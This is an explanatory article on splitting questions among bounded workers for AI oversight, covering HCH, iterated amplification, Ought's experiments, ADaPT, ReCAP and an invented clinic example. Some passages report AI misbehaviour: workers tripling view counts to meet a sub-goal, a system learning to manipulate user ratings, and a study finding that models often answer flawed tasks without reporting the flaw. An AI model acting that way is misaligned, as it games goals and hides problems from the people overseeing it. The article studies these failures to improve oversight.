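# Revising a task decomposition midway when sub-results overturn the original plan

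## How bounded workers answer a large question by splitting it

Task decomposition means dividing a large question into smaller ones, giving these to separate workers, and combining their answers. Committees do this when they divide an inquiry among their members. Developers of AI systems do it with language models, which can write the sub-questions as well as answer them. Someone has to choose the division before any of the sub-questions has been answered. Partway through the work, an answer sometimes shows that the division was wrong.

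### Factored cognition and HCH

Factored cognition is a way of working in which a person who finds an answer that overturns the plan mostly cannot tell the others, though she could in an ordinary team. *Factored Cognition*, a project page by the nonprofit research group Ought, describes the aim as solving difficult problems by combining small contributions from workers who don't know the big picture. A worker here is a person or an AI model that does one short piece of the work and sees only what that piece requires.

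Ought explains the idea with a thought experiment. A person with 15 minutes at a computer can answer some questions. She could answer more if she could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who are just as able and motivated, also have 15 minutes each, and run so fast that their answers appear at once. If each copy then had 100 copies of her own, there would be 10,101 people in total, including the original. Together they would have about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although the original person would still spend only 15 minutes.

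Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher whose work Ought's project draws on, described the limit of this process in 2016. In *Humans consulting HCH*, he imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would with access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

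Nobody can build HCH, but it serves as a target for real systems to approximate. A comment under the post explains why a version in which a prediction program plays the copies can't be built. The program first learns to predict the person alone, and each further level takes another round of training, so the full HCH would take infinitely many rounds. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018) describes HCH as an infinite tree of people in boxes and distinguishes two versions. In weak HCH, the people can only ask, answer and break down questions. In strong HCH, they can also talk to one another directly and write to a shared memory. Zhu thinks weak HCH would struggle with a task that needs a lot of accumulated knowledge, such as designing a rocket when nobody in the tree starts out knowing calculus. It would struggle with surprises for much the same reason, since a fact that one person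 discovers can travel only upwards, in that person's answer to the question they received.

### Why people proposed it for overseeing AI

Developers training an AI system need a way to tell good output from bad. The rules provide one in the game of Go, and a person can judge the labels given to photographs. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) covers tasks where neither method works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can't perform them or take in enough of the situation to judge someone else's performance. *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, a 2019 talk by Ought, gives the more everyday example of a person who is choosing between glasses and laser eye surgery but doesn't feel well placed to decide.

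Christiano and his co-authors give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Training on long-term outcomes would mean waiting ten years for each new piece of evidence. With training on something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, a capable system may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

Their alternative, iterated amplification, puts a person H in charge of several copies of an AI system X. H reads a question Q and writes a sub-question Q₁, and a copy of X returns an answer A₁. H reads A₁, writes Q₂, and continues for a fixed number of rounds k before giving a final answer A to Q. The record of the exchange is the sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A). X then trains on pairs of questions and final answers until it can give the final answer directly, and this better X helps H with the next batch. H only has to choose the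 next sub-question and decide what the sub-answers add up to, rather than make a snap judgment about a whole transit system. The paper's hope is that X learns H's values from those choices along with the skill.

Splitting a question is attractive for oversight because people can judge small steps when they cannot judge the whole. Christiano and his co-authors' key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of the agent X can do better than one copy, and they leave a convincing demonstration on real tasks to future work. Zhu lists as an open problem whether a tree of well-meaning workers stays well-meaning as a whole.

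### Ought's scheme step by step

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, published in March 2018, gives a more detailed design and builds the scheme up from almost nothing. H is now a human worker with 15 minutes, and f(x, n) is a procedure that solves a task x with at most n calls to such workers. A call is one short turn by one worker, and the scheme measures the work used by counting calls.

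The simplest procedure passes the task to one worker and takes what comes back, f(x, n) = H(x), which solves whatever a person can solve in 15 minutes. A better one forms a relay. With three calls it reads

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

where the innermost worker starts from a blank and each worker further out receives the task, the number of calls left and the previous partial answer. Recursion goes further and lets every worker put questions to other workers, who can do the same, up to a shared limit of n calls. Remove the limit and the result is HCH.

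Each worker sees a *workspace* containing the question, the sub-questions asked so far with their answers, and a space for the reply. Ought's example question is "What is 351 × 5019?"

1. The top worker finds the question, an empty body and an empty reply. She asks "What is 300 × 5019?"
2. Another worker opens a new workspace that contains this sub-question and nothing about 351. He returns 1,505,700, which appears in the top workspace.
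3. She asks "What is 50 × 5019?" and gets 250,950.
4. She asks "What is 1505700 + 250950 + 5019?" and gets 1,761,669.
5. She copies that number into the reply, and the workspace closes.

The set of sub-questions chosen for a question is its *split*. Each sub-question can have its own split. The main question and everything below it form a *tree*, and a *branch* is one sub-question and everything below it.

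If the top worker waits for the answer to a sub-question, she gets extra time to think, which breaks the 15-minute rule. Ought therefore prefers to stop the clock and let a different worker pick up the workspace when the answer arrives. If each sub-question needs one turn, the multiplication then takes seven calls, with four workers in succession at the top and three below. Whatever the first of the four had in mind is lost unless she wrote it in the notes. This matters a good deal for changing a plan later, because the worker who receives an answer that doesn't fit the plan is usually not the one who chose the split, and may not know the reason for it.

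Ought limits the number of calls by attaching a *budget* to every workspace. A worker who asks a sub-question sets a maximum for how much of the budget that sub-question and everything below it may use. The answer comes back with the number of calls it took, and the scheme deducts only that number from the parent's budget, so the parent keeps any calls the branch did not use.

So far, every piece of data has to fit into a message that someone can read in a quarter of an hour, which rules out a book or a list of a million numbers. *Pointers* remove this limit. A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of data, and a worker can pass it on without reading the data. If the top worker writes "What is [300] * [5019]?", with square brackets around the numbers, the next worker sees only "What is #1 * #2?" He can ask a further sub-question, "Is #1 equal to 1?", without looking at #1. He can also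 *unlock* #2, which replaces the label with the data, and read 5019. A worker can pass on a book as a few sentences and a pointer to the rest. Ought also suggests putting off sub-questions until somebody needs their answers, so that a change of plan wastes less work.

With recursion and pointers, the scheme is computationally universal, which means that workers following suitable steps could carry out any computation a computer can. This guarantees that the tree can follow a correct procedure once somebody has one, but it doesn't show whether a succession of people with 15 minutes each will think of the right sub-questions. Ought had not yet found out when it published a progress report a few months after the taxonomy. It reported that it had run only informal experiments with a single user, and that it planned to try about five people to learn how much harder splitting becomes when the workers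 really are isolated from one another.

### A split is a guess

The rules of arithmetic guarantee that 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019 add up to 351 × 5019, so the person who writes the sub-questions knows the split is correct before anyone answers them.

The experiments that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei ran are similar. They trained X on five toy tasks, including finding the distance between two points in a network and applying a reshuffling of 64 items many times. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as it did from the correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the tasks in ways that were mathematically known to work. For example, applying a reshuffling 2k times is the same as applying it k times and then k times again. Sub-answers could be wrong, and the program could reply "?" when they were inconsistent or inconclusive, but the plan itself was never in doubt. Christiano,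 Shlegeris and Amodei state that these experiments don't show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

To choose between two designs for a transit system, the paper proposes comparing their usefulness, comparing their total cost, and searching for risks or problems with either. This list is sensible but not provably complete. Whoever writes it has not yet seen the passenger forecasts or the construction bids, and would not have time to read them all. Christiano and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a person may be able to split a question about a hundred-page design document without reading it, which lets the method handle material too large for anyone to read. But it also means the split is a guess based on what such documents usually contain.

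A poor guess at how to split the question does little harm when the goal is to train X. According to the paper, the split need not be efficient. Its answers only have to be better than X's own, because any improvement gives X something to learn from. Someone who means to act on the answer needs more than an improvement. A comparison of two transit designs that leaves out the flood plain under one of them may well be better than a snap judgement and still lead the city to build in the wrong place.

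Asking the sub-questions one at a time reduces the problem, because in the sequence (Q, Q₁, A₁, …) the person writes Q₂ after reading A₁ and can change course. But she must decide how much of the budget Q₁ may use before she asks it, which requires some idea of what will follow. A job that takes many hours of human work also goes much faster if several branches run at once, but then she has to write their questions together at the start.

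Some designers fix the split even earlier, for a whole class of tasks. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) describes a software-writing system that follows the software industry's traditional sequence of design, coding, code completion, review and testing. The language model doesn't have to plan, which saves work and makes results vary less, but the survey criticizes such a hierarchy as too rigid to fit the particular input. A worker that writes a split for one question can at least base it on that question, but still has to write it before seeing any of the sub-results.

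### Three things that can go wrong

A bad top-level answer may come from a problem with a sub-answer, the split or the main question, and each problem calls for a different remedy. Ought's multiplication example can illustrate all three cases.

Suppose the worker who receives "What is 300 × 5019?" drops a zero and returns 150,570. The answer is wrong, but the sub-question and the plan are sound, so asking again or asking several workers can fix the error. Zhu's FAQ describes work on *reliability amplification*, which aims to combine workers who are right, say, 80% of the time into a group that is almost always right. If the question has two possible answers and the workers err independently, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority of five about 94%.

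Suppose instead that the top worker forgets the last unit of 351. She asks for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019, gets two correct answers, adds them and replies 1,756,650, which is 5,019 too low. The correct sub-answers do not settle the parent question, because they would be the same if the question had been 350 × 5019, which has a different answer. Having more workers check the two products would not correct the total, since both products are already right.

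Or suppose the arithmetic is right but the main question rests on a false assumption. A buyer wants the price of 351 chairs at 5,019 each, but the hall has room for only 315. No way of splitting "What is 351 × 5019?" will give the figure the buyer needs.

Splits that fail to settle the parent question occur in practice too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini break test questions into sub-tasks, nearly nine per question on average. The model answered each sub-task and stated its confidence, people recruited online gave their own answers where that confidence fell below 0.8, and the model combined the results. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on a set of search questions and by 25 on questions about long texts, but it did not rise on three sets of questions about deception. The task in those three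 sets was to judge whether an AI system was behaving suspiciously, but the model split up the subject matter of the conversation instead. For example, a conversation containing gardening advice produced sub-tasks on gardening. No sub-task covered whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so even perfect answers about gardening would have left that question open.

The researchers tried the method only on the questions where the model was least confident, which left around thirty on deception across all three sets. With so few questions, a measured effect of zero could hide a modest one in either direction. The explanation for this result deserves more weight than the result itself, because it comes from reading the splits.

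Zhu gives a hypothetical case with higher stakes, in which an operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. One group of AI workers proposes the sub-goal of raising views, and another group pursues it competently without understanding its purpose, for instance by counting every view three times. Each group did what its own workspace called for. Ought also warns that failures can go unnoticed when every step looks right to the worker who takes it and nobody sees the whole, and suggests a command that would let workers inspect the tree itself.

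A wrong answer to a good sub-question calls for checking but does not change the plan. The plan has to change when the sub-questions do not settle the parent question, or when the main question rests on a false assumption. These problems are harder to catch because the answers that reveal them are usually correct. Ought's basic scheme also does not allow the plan to be revised, because a workspace closes once its worker has replied. Partly for this reason, Ought considers workspaces that stay open to later correction.

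### The clinic and its water filter

In an invented example, a clinic asks whether to buy water filter A or B and allows 60 calls for the answer. The first workers split this into three questions: what each filter will cost over five years (Q1), how well it cleans the water (Q2), and who can repair it (Q3). They plan 40 calls and leave the other 20 unassigned. Each branch finishes before the next begins.

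On the fifth call in Q2, a worker looking for data on the clinic's water supply finds a test report showing that the water contains arsenic, which neither filter removes.

| Step | Planned calls | Calls spent when the report turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the question | 2 | 2 |
| Q1: cost over five years | 12 | 12 |
| Q2: how well each filter cleans the water | 15 | 5 |
| Q3: who can repair it | 10 | 0 |
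| Combining the answers | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 19 |

Of the 60 calls, 41 remain. Finishing the plan as it stands would take 21 of them.

No worker has made a mistake, and the costs in Q1 may be exactly right. The fault is in either the split or the main question, and the test report alone does not show which. If the clinic can install a separate arsenic unit next to either filter, then A or B is still a real choice, and the split merely lacked a sub-question about what the water contains. If the clinic needs a different kind of filter, the main question rested on the false assumption that A or B would do. A sub-question about the risks of either option, like the one in the transit example, might have revealed the arsenic, but if it came last, it would have done so only after the clinic had paid for everything else.

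The worker who holds the report has little of the information needed to decide any of this. Her workspace contains Q2, some notes and the work from four earlier calls. It may not include the clinic's question, and it doesn't show what Q1 found or that Q3 is pending. She could truthfully answer Q2 with "Filter A removes more sediment and bacteria than filter B." The last worker would then combine that answer with the costs and the repairs, and the clinic would buy a filter that leaves the arsenic in the water.

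## Opening sub-questions late so that a change of plan costs less

The clinic's workers had made 19 calls when the arsenic turned up, and 12 of those were about the five-year costs of two filters that the clinic may never buy. They could not have known about the arsenic when they split the question, but the discovery would have wasted less work if they had left the costs until later.

*Lazy expansion* means leaving a sub-question unworked until somebody needs its answer, while *eager expansion* means starting all the sub-questions as soon as they exist. Ought mentions this choice only briefly in its taxonomy because it affects how many calls the work takes, not what a tree could achieve with unlimited calls. The choice matters for the clinic because it has only 60 calls.

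### How Patchwork handles unfinished answers

Ought's *Patchwork* is a small command-line program for trying out recursive question-answering. It lets a worker use an answer before anyone has found it. She can read every sub-question in her workspace, but each answer first appears as a locked pointer, such as $a1 for the answer to her first sub-question.

A locked pointer works the same way whether or not the answer behind it exists yet. In Ought's example, a worker asks three questions in a row without waiting for answers, putting the pointer to the first answer into the second question and the pointer to the second answer into the third. If she then unlocks the third answer, the program pauses the workspace and wakes her successor when that answer arrives.

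The clinic's workers could use this to write their last question at the start, before anyone has begun any of the three branches: "Given the costs in #1, the cleaning results in #2 and the repair options in #3, which filter should the clinic buy?" If the worker who picks up this question unlocks #2 first and reads about the arsenic, she has no reason to unlock #1 or #3. If the program starts a branch only when someone unlocks its answer, the 22 calls planned for costs and repairs are never made.

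This only works if she unlocks #2 early. While workers pass an answer along unread, they can't learn from it that the plan is wrong. They also can't tell if the answer never arrived, perhaps because the sub-question made no sense or its budget was too small. In an example from Ought's documentation, a worker further along receives the question "What is 7 * [I can't answer that question]?"

### Working ahead on a guess

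To deal with failed answers, Ought proposed that the program prepare for both success and failure of each sub-question and carry on with the likelier outcome. If that guess proved wrong, the program would go back, take up the other outcome and discard any work that depended on the guess. Ought compares this *speculative execution* to the way a processor predicts which path a program will take and starts on it early. The program could also guess the wording of an answer, or the value behind a pointer, and correct itself later. Ought lists all of this as future work, so Patchwork shows how lazy pointers behave but provides no evidence about speculation.

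Eager expansion is speculative, because anyone who starts the clinic's three branches together assumes that no branch's answer will make the other two pointless.

Going back is easy if the discarded work consists only of answers, but harder once a worker has done something in the world. Ought distinguishes looking something up on Wikipedia, which a worker can repeat without harm, from talking to a user, where each message changes the situation. If a worker on Q3 has already booked a visit from a repair firm, discarding her answer doesn't cancel the visit. Speculative work is therefore safest in branches where the workers only read and calculate.

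### What each order costs the clinic

The table compares three plans for the invented clinic, on the assumption that each open branch makes one call per round.

| Plan | Round in which the arsenic report turns up | Calls spent by then | Rounds to finish if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1, then Q2, then Q3 | 19 | 19 | 40 |
| Q2 first, the rest unopened | 7 | 7 | 40 |
| All three at once | 7 | 17 | 18 |

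Every plan starts with two calls to split the question, and the report turns up on the fifth call in Q2. If all three branches run at once, the workers find the report no sooner than if they had opened only Q2, and by then they have also made five calls on costs and five on repairs.

Opening sub-questions late saves calls when the plan fails, but the eager plan is much faster when there is no surprise. It needs two rounds for the split, 15 for the longest branch and one to combine the answers. At 15 minutes a round, that takes four and a half hours, compared with ten hours for working through one branch at a time.

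### Which branch to open first

Opening Q2 first looks clever because whoever drew up the table already knew where the arsenic was. At the start, the workers can only estimate how likely each branch is to overturn the split. They might put the chances at 0.02 for Q1, 0.15 for Q2 and 0.04 for Q3.

They should open first the branch with the highest chance of overturning the split per call. If *p* is a branch's chance and *c* its cost in calls, they compare *p*/*c*:

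- Q1: 0.02 / 12 = 0.0017
- Q2: 0.15 / 15 = 0.0100
- Q3: 0.04 / 10 = 0.0040

This gives the order Q2, Q3, Q1. To find the expected number of calls on the branches, multiply each branch's cost by the chance that the workers get as far as opening it:

- Q2, Q3, Q1: 15 + 0.85 × 10 + 0.85 × 0.96 × 12 = 33.3
- Q1, Q2, Q3: 12 + 0.98 × 15 + 0.98 × 0.85 × 10 = 35.0

Swapping two neighbouring branches shows why the rule works. If the workers move Q2 ahead of Q1, they save the 12 calls on Q1 whenever Q2 overturns the split, an average saving of 0.15 × 12 = 1.8 calls. They no longer save the 15 calls on Q2 when Q1 overturns the split, an average loss of 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 calls. The swap therefore saves 1.5 calls on average. It doesn't affect later branches, because the workers reach those only if both Q1 and Q2 leave the split standing, whichever came first. In general, branch A should come before branch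 B when *p*_A × *c*_B is greater than *p*_B × *c*_A, which is the same as comparing *p*/*c*. Ordering the branches by fewest calls would give Q3, Q1, Q2 and an average of 35.6 calls, which is worse than the order the clinic started with.

The rule comes from research on sequential testing, the problem of finding out a system's state at the lowest expected testing cost. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, credits the proof to a 1972 paper by Butterworth on testing for faults. Butterworth showed that when a system works only if every part works, the tester should check the parts in increasing order of test cost divided by chance of failure. A split into sub-questions is a system of this kind, since one answer is enough to overturn it.

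The saving of 1.7 calls is small because there is an 80% chance that no branch overturns the split, in which case the workers need all 37 calls whatever the order. The order matters in the other 20% of cases, and in the arsenic case it saves 12 calls. These figures may overstate the benefit, since some of the work on costs might still be usable under a new plan.

### Where the rule needs care

The calculation assumes that the chances are independent, so that an uneventful answer to one question leaves the chances for the others unchanged. That may be false for the clinic, because a remote site could have both unusual water and nobody nearby to repair a filter. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is NP-complete when test results can depend on one another in any way, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. One method keeps the expected cost within four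 times the minimum. With three branches, the workers can compare all six orders, provided they can estimate how the chances depend on one another.

The rule still holds under one kind of dependence. *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis* (2013) considers a machine that has failed because of exactly one faulty part. Ruling out one part makes each of the others more likely to be faulty, but the best order still follows the ratio of cost to probability.

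The calculation also assumes that the workers see a fault only when a branch ends, but the arsenic turned up on the fifth of 15 calls. If the workers had expected the main risk in Q2 to show that early, they could have made "What does the clinic's water contain?" a separate sub-question, with a 0.15 chance of finding a fault in only five calls. Asking that first, then Q3, then Q1, and finally the other ten calls of Q2 would lower the expected number of calls to 31.3. This saves more calls than asking all of Q2 first.

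Sometimes workers can't start one question until they have the answer to another. It may then be worth starting a low-risk question early because a risky one depends on it. Ünlüyurt describes a fast exact method for cases where each test depends directly on at most one other, as in a tree where a sub-question depends only on its parent. With arbitrary restrictions on the order, the problem is NP-complete again.

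The chances are guesses too, and a worker may read an answer that should overturn the split and not notice. The order therefore depends on the chance that the branch contains such an answer *and* that somebody recognizes it. Q2 stays first as long as this combined chance is above 0.06, so opening it first is still right even if the workers overlook the arsenic more than half the time. Ünlüyurt also remarks that studies applying these methods to real data are quite rare, so the rule is proven mathematically but has been tested much less in practice.

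If the clinic is in a hurry, it can mix the two approaches. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021) studies testers who can run several tests at once and must know the system's state by a deadline, at the lowest expected cost. For the clinic, one such schedule is to run Q2 alone and then, if the split survives, to run Q1 and Q3 together. With faults again visible only at the end of a branch, the plans compare as follows:

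| Plan | Rounds if nothing goes wrong | Expected calls on the branches |
|---|---|---|
| Q2, then Q3, then Q1 | 40 | 33.3 |
| Q2, then Q1 and Q3 together | 30 | 33.6 |
| All three at once | 18 | 36.7 |

The mixed plan saves ten rounds but uses about a third of a call more. That is a good tradeoff for most people, and it requires only a rough idea of which branch is the risky one.

### ADaPT: splitting a task after a worker fails

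The workers in the example write their three questions first and open them late. They could also put off splitting the task. In *ADaPT*, Prasad, Koller and colleagues (2023) built a language-model agent that splits a task only after failing at it.

1. A model in the role of executor attempts the whole task.
2. If it reports failure or runs out of steps, a model in the role of planner splits the task, usually into three to five sub-tasks.
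3. The executor attempts each sub-task, and the planner splits any that fail, down to a fixed depth.

The planner also states whether all the sub-tasks must succeed or one is enough. For instance, an agent looking for a mug searches the countertop and tries the cabinet only if it finds no mug there. Prasad and colleagues kept the plans short because a ten-step plan for fetching a mug from an unknown place would depend on a guess about where the mug is.

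In the tests, the agent used GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The tasks were household chores in a text-only simulated home (ALFWorld), shopping instructions on a simulated website (WebShop), and recipes for making items from the game Minecraft (TextCraft). Of the rival methods, ReAct chooses one action at a time without a separate plan, Plan-and-Execute writes a plan once and never changes it, and Reflexion retries the whole task after writing notes on what went wrong. The table shows the percentage of tasks each method completed.

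| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 43.3 | 32 | 19 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 43.3 | 17 | 27 |
| Reflexion | 57.5 | 35 | 32 |
| ADaPT | 71.6 | 44 | 52 |

The fixed plan beat ReAct on TextCraft, where the recipe largely dictates the split, and made no difference in the simulated home. On the shopping site, where the right next step depends on the search results, it did much worse than having no plan. This fits the idea that a split made in advance helps when its writer knows the structure of the task and hurts when she has to guess it, though three sets of tasks are too few to settle the matter.

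ADaPT used about as many model calls as Reflexion, so extra calls don't explain its lead over that method. Retrying alone wasn't enough either. ReAct with retries scored 47.8% on ALFWorld, 30% on WebShop and 15% on TextCraft.

These gains come from splitting tasks late, and they provide little evidence about revision. ADaPT adds detail beneath a failed sub-task but doesn't change the other sub-tasks in the plan above it. It also does this only after a failure, and the executor itself decides whether it has failed. Prasad and colleagues found this judgment reliable in their tests, where the simulated world responds to every action, but they suggest that tasks such as question answering may need better self-assessment. In the clinic, the worker on Q2 can compare the two filters correctly and report success, and an agent built like ADaPT would then move on to the repairs.

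### ReCAP: revising the rest of the plan after every step

AI systems that change the plan itself are less common. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of multi-agent AI systems, that these systems mostly can't reorganize themselves even after someone has found the cause of a failure.

A single agent can more easily delay opening sub-questions. In *ReCAP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a complete list of sub-tasks but attempts only the first. If that sub-task is too large for one action, the model splits it in the same way. Whenever a sub-task ends, the program shows the model its earlier reasoning, the rest of the list and the latest result, and asks it to refine the list. Because this happens after successes as well as failures, a correct but surprising result can change the plan.

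Zhang and colleagues tested this mainly in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen, using GPT-4o with a single attempt at each task. When every action finished instantly, ReCAP completed 70% of tasks and ReAct 38%. When boiling and frying took time and the agent was supposed to do something else while waiting, ReCAP completed 53% and ReAct 24%. In one task, the agent had to cut an onion, but a lettuce was on the board. ReAct repeatedly put the onion on top of the lettuce and took it off again. ReCAP returned to its plan, added a step to move the lettuce, and continued.

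The same experiments come closest to comparing revision with late splitting. ADaPT completed 40% of the tasks with instant actions and 14% of those with delays, so in this kitchen late splitting alone did no better than ReAct overall. However, Zhang and colleagues had to adapt ADaPT to the kitchen themselves, and revision is not the only difference between the two methods. ReCAP also keeps all its work in one running record that the model can read, while ADaPT handles sub-tasks in separate contexts. No experiment removed only the revision step, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from revising.

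In one test on a single burger recipe, success fell from 80% to 55% when the program returned the model to the plan without showing it the earlier reasoning. If this holds more widely, a worker who has to change how a task was split should see why the previous worker split it that way. In Ought's scheme, that depends on whether the notes explain it.

On FEVER, where the agent checks factual claims against Wikipedia, ReCAP and ReAct both scored 63.5%. This is the test most like a research question, but most of its tasks take fewer than ten actions, which leaves little plan to revise. Routine revision also adds to the cost. The 134 household tasks cost $118.40 with ReCAP, which succeeded on 91% of them, and $37.89 with ReAct, which succeeded on 84%.

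ReCAP's instructions also tell the model not to create sub-tasks beyond its current task. It could drop the question about repairs or add one about arsenic, but it has no step for telling the clinic that the choice between A and B was the wrong one to offer. When the model revises the list, it usually has the steps of the sub-task available, because everything is in the same record. A worker in Patchwork sees only a locked answer. She can unlock a second pointer to the workspace that produced it, which might contain the arsenic report, but a sensible-looking comparison of two filters gives her no particular reason to look.

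## Signs that the question was split wrongly

Unlocking the work behind an answer uses a call, so a worker first needs some reason to suspect the answer. She may find one in her own workspace, but often the reason is in the workspace of someone further down the tree, and it helps her only if that worker reports it up the tree.

### Five signs in a single workspace

A sub-question may rest on a false assumption. Suppose a worker on Q2 in the clinic example asks, "Which of the two filters makes the clinic's water safe to drink?" This assumes that one of them does. The worker who picks up the question and finds the arsenic report can see that "A" and "B" would both be wrong answers.

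An answer may be correct but have no bearing on the parent question. To check, a worker can imagine the opposite answer and ask whether it would change the answer to the parent question. Now that arsenic has turned up, which filter removes more bacteria no longer matters to the clinic, unless it can deal with the arsenic separately.

Answers may contradict each other. For example, the workers on Q1 might add up the cost of five years of cartridges for filter B, while the workers on Q3 find that its maker will stop selling them after two years. Someone may have made a mistake, and asking again would show it. If both answers are still the same, the question was split wrongly, because whoever split it assumed the clinic could run either filter for five years.

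A branch overrunning its budget is weak evidence that the question was split wrongly. Q2 could use all 15 of its planned calls without reaching an answer if its workers kept searching for an independent test of filter B that nobody has done. But a sound question can also overrun because it is hard, or because its author may have set the budget too low.

A worker may also find something that matters more than her question, as in the arsenic report. Such a finding is easy to lose, because she can answer Q2 correctly without mentioning it.

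Whoever is reading the evidence usually discovers false assumptions and unexpected findings. Irrelevant answers, contradictions and overruns show up one level higher, in the parent's workspace, where the parent can compare several answers and the resources each one used.

### Faults that no workspace shows

A missing sub-question produces none of the five signs, because nobody opens a workspace for it. If no one had looked for data on the clinic's water, all three branches would have returned correct, consistent answers within budget, and the clinic would have bought an unsuitable filter.

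The wording of a sub-question can also change the subject without anyone noticing. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on requests for simple facts, such as the release years of five books. In one arrangement, a planning copy of the model wrote a question about each title and sent it to a working copy, which could search the web and returned only its final answer. For *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5's planning copy asked about a song of the same name, and the working copy replied 2015, the year the song came out. The question was clear and the answer was correct for the song. The year was also plausible for the book, so the reply gave the planning copy no obvious sign of the mistake.

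The planning copy had guessed, because the novel came out after its training data ended. When GPT-5 told a worker what kind of work such a recent title was, it was right only 4 to 6% of the time. Its accuracy on the recent books was 60% when it had to delegate and 91% when a single copy searched on its own. On older books, which the planner was more likely to recognize, the figures were 93% and 95%. Asking one question per title was sound in both cases, so delegation probably lowered accuracy largely because of what the planner added to the questions and what the workers left out of their replies.

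The order of the work can be wrong too. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a benchmark study of AI agents in business workflows, describes an agent that asked for a quality check before creating the version of the code to be checked. The checking agent failed because that version didn't exist yet, and the first agent never asked again once it was ready.

*SemaClaw* (2026) points out that a planner's mistakes reach every worker below it before anyone can detect them. To work out afterwards whether the split, the work or the handover was at fault, someone has to reconstruct the full record. Reflection, which gives a worker a pointer to the tree, is meant to make that possible, but even a worker who sees everything may suspect a flaw and be unable to find it.

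### Ought's experiments with people

Late in 2018, Ought tested how well people can solve problems in pieces. It ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the research institute MIRI and similar organizations. Participants worked on a tree of questions and workspaces in Ought's web app, Mosaic. In all but one session, they answered reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test. They usually had 90 seconds per workspace in all but the last session.

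Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, or about twelve times as long. The participants solved only a few of them before their hour was up, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all with more time. Anyone who bases a time budget on how long she would need alone will therefore see overruns even when the question was split well. The participants hadn't settled whether a worker with time to spare should use it up or return it. If some workers always use up their time, a branch may reach its limit even though nothing is wrong with it.

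Ought concluded that the 90-second limit made people frantic and perhaps made the problems harder than necessary. It became more interested in limiting the text that goes in and out of each workspace, for instance to 400 characters. That would give a worker time to notice a bad question but little room to explain what is wrong with it.

In Ought's other app, Relay, participants worked in sequence rather than in a tree. Each spent ten minutes on a mathematical or programming puzzle from the website Project Euler, then left notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved 4. Some inherited errors from earlier participants, and it was hard to trust strangers' work. Writing tests for parts of the problem seemed to help, as the next person could then check the work on those parts without having to trust whoever did it.

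The low success rate doesn't show that splitting failed, because some participants could not have solved these puzzles alone even with unlimited time, and each problem received only about 70 minutes of work on average. Ought called both sets of experiments "exploratory" and meant them to improve its methods, not to provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition. Ought also did not measure revision, so nobody knows how often participants recognized a bad split or what they did about it.

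### Workers who can only answer

A worker in Patchwork can ask a sub-question, rewrite her notes, unlock a pointer or reply. The program passes only the reply up the tree, and it treats whatever she types there as the answer. In an example from Ought's notes on Patchwork, "I can't answer that question" ends up inside another worker's multiplication. Because the first worker was honest, the second can at least see that something went wrong. If the first had guessed 12, the second would have received "What is 7 * 12?" and answered it.

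AI models often answer a flawed question without pointing out the flaw. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle. In some tasks, the model was told that an attached file contained everything it needed, but the file was incomplete, ambiguous or irrelevant. These tasks rested on a false assumption, much like a bad sub-question. On average, the models gave a definite answer to 76% of them without mentioning the problem. When the file was fine but the tool for reading it was broken, the average was 62.5%.

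The researchers then changed the instructions for three of the models. In one test, they removed the fixed answer format that many tasks had required, such as choosing one of several options. In another, they told the models not to guess and to report anything unusual. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which the model did not report the problem.

| Model | Fixed format | No fixed format | No instruction to report problems | Instruction to report problems |
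|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 25.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 83.3 | 50.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5 | 52.5 | 77.5 | 30.0 |

Both changes helped a good deal, but neither solved the problem. The format test compared a fixed format with no format, so it doesn't show whether a fixed format with a place to report problems would have done better.

### A return format with four cases

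Some recent systems have such a place. In *E³-Orch* (2026), a worker returns either an answer or the word "FAILED" with a reason, and the instructions forbid any comment after the answer. The worker who found the arsenic has a good answer to Q2, so under these rules she would return it and leave out the report, even though *E³-Orch* shows each worker the overall task, which would help her see why the report matters.

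Four cases cover the signs that a worker at the bottom of the tree can see:

| Reply | What the worker adds | Example from Q2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The evidence for it | "Filter A removes more sediment and bacteria than filter B." |
| Cannot answer | What she tried and what is missing | "I found no independent test of filter B." |
| The question rests on a false assumption | The assumption and the evidence against it | "The question assumes that one filter makes the water safe. Neither removes the arsenic in it." |
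| Found something the parent should know | The finding and why it may matter | "The test report in #4 shows arsenic, which neither filter removes." |

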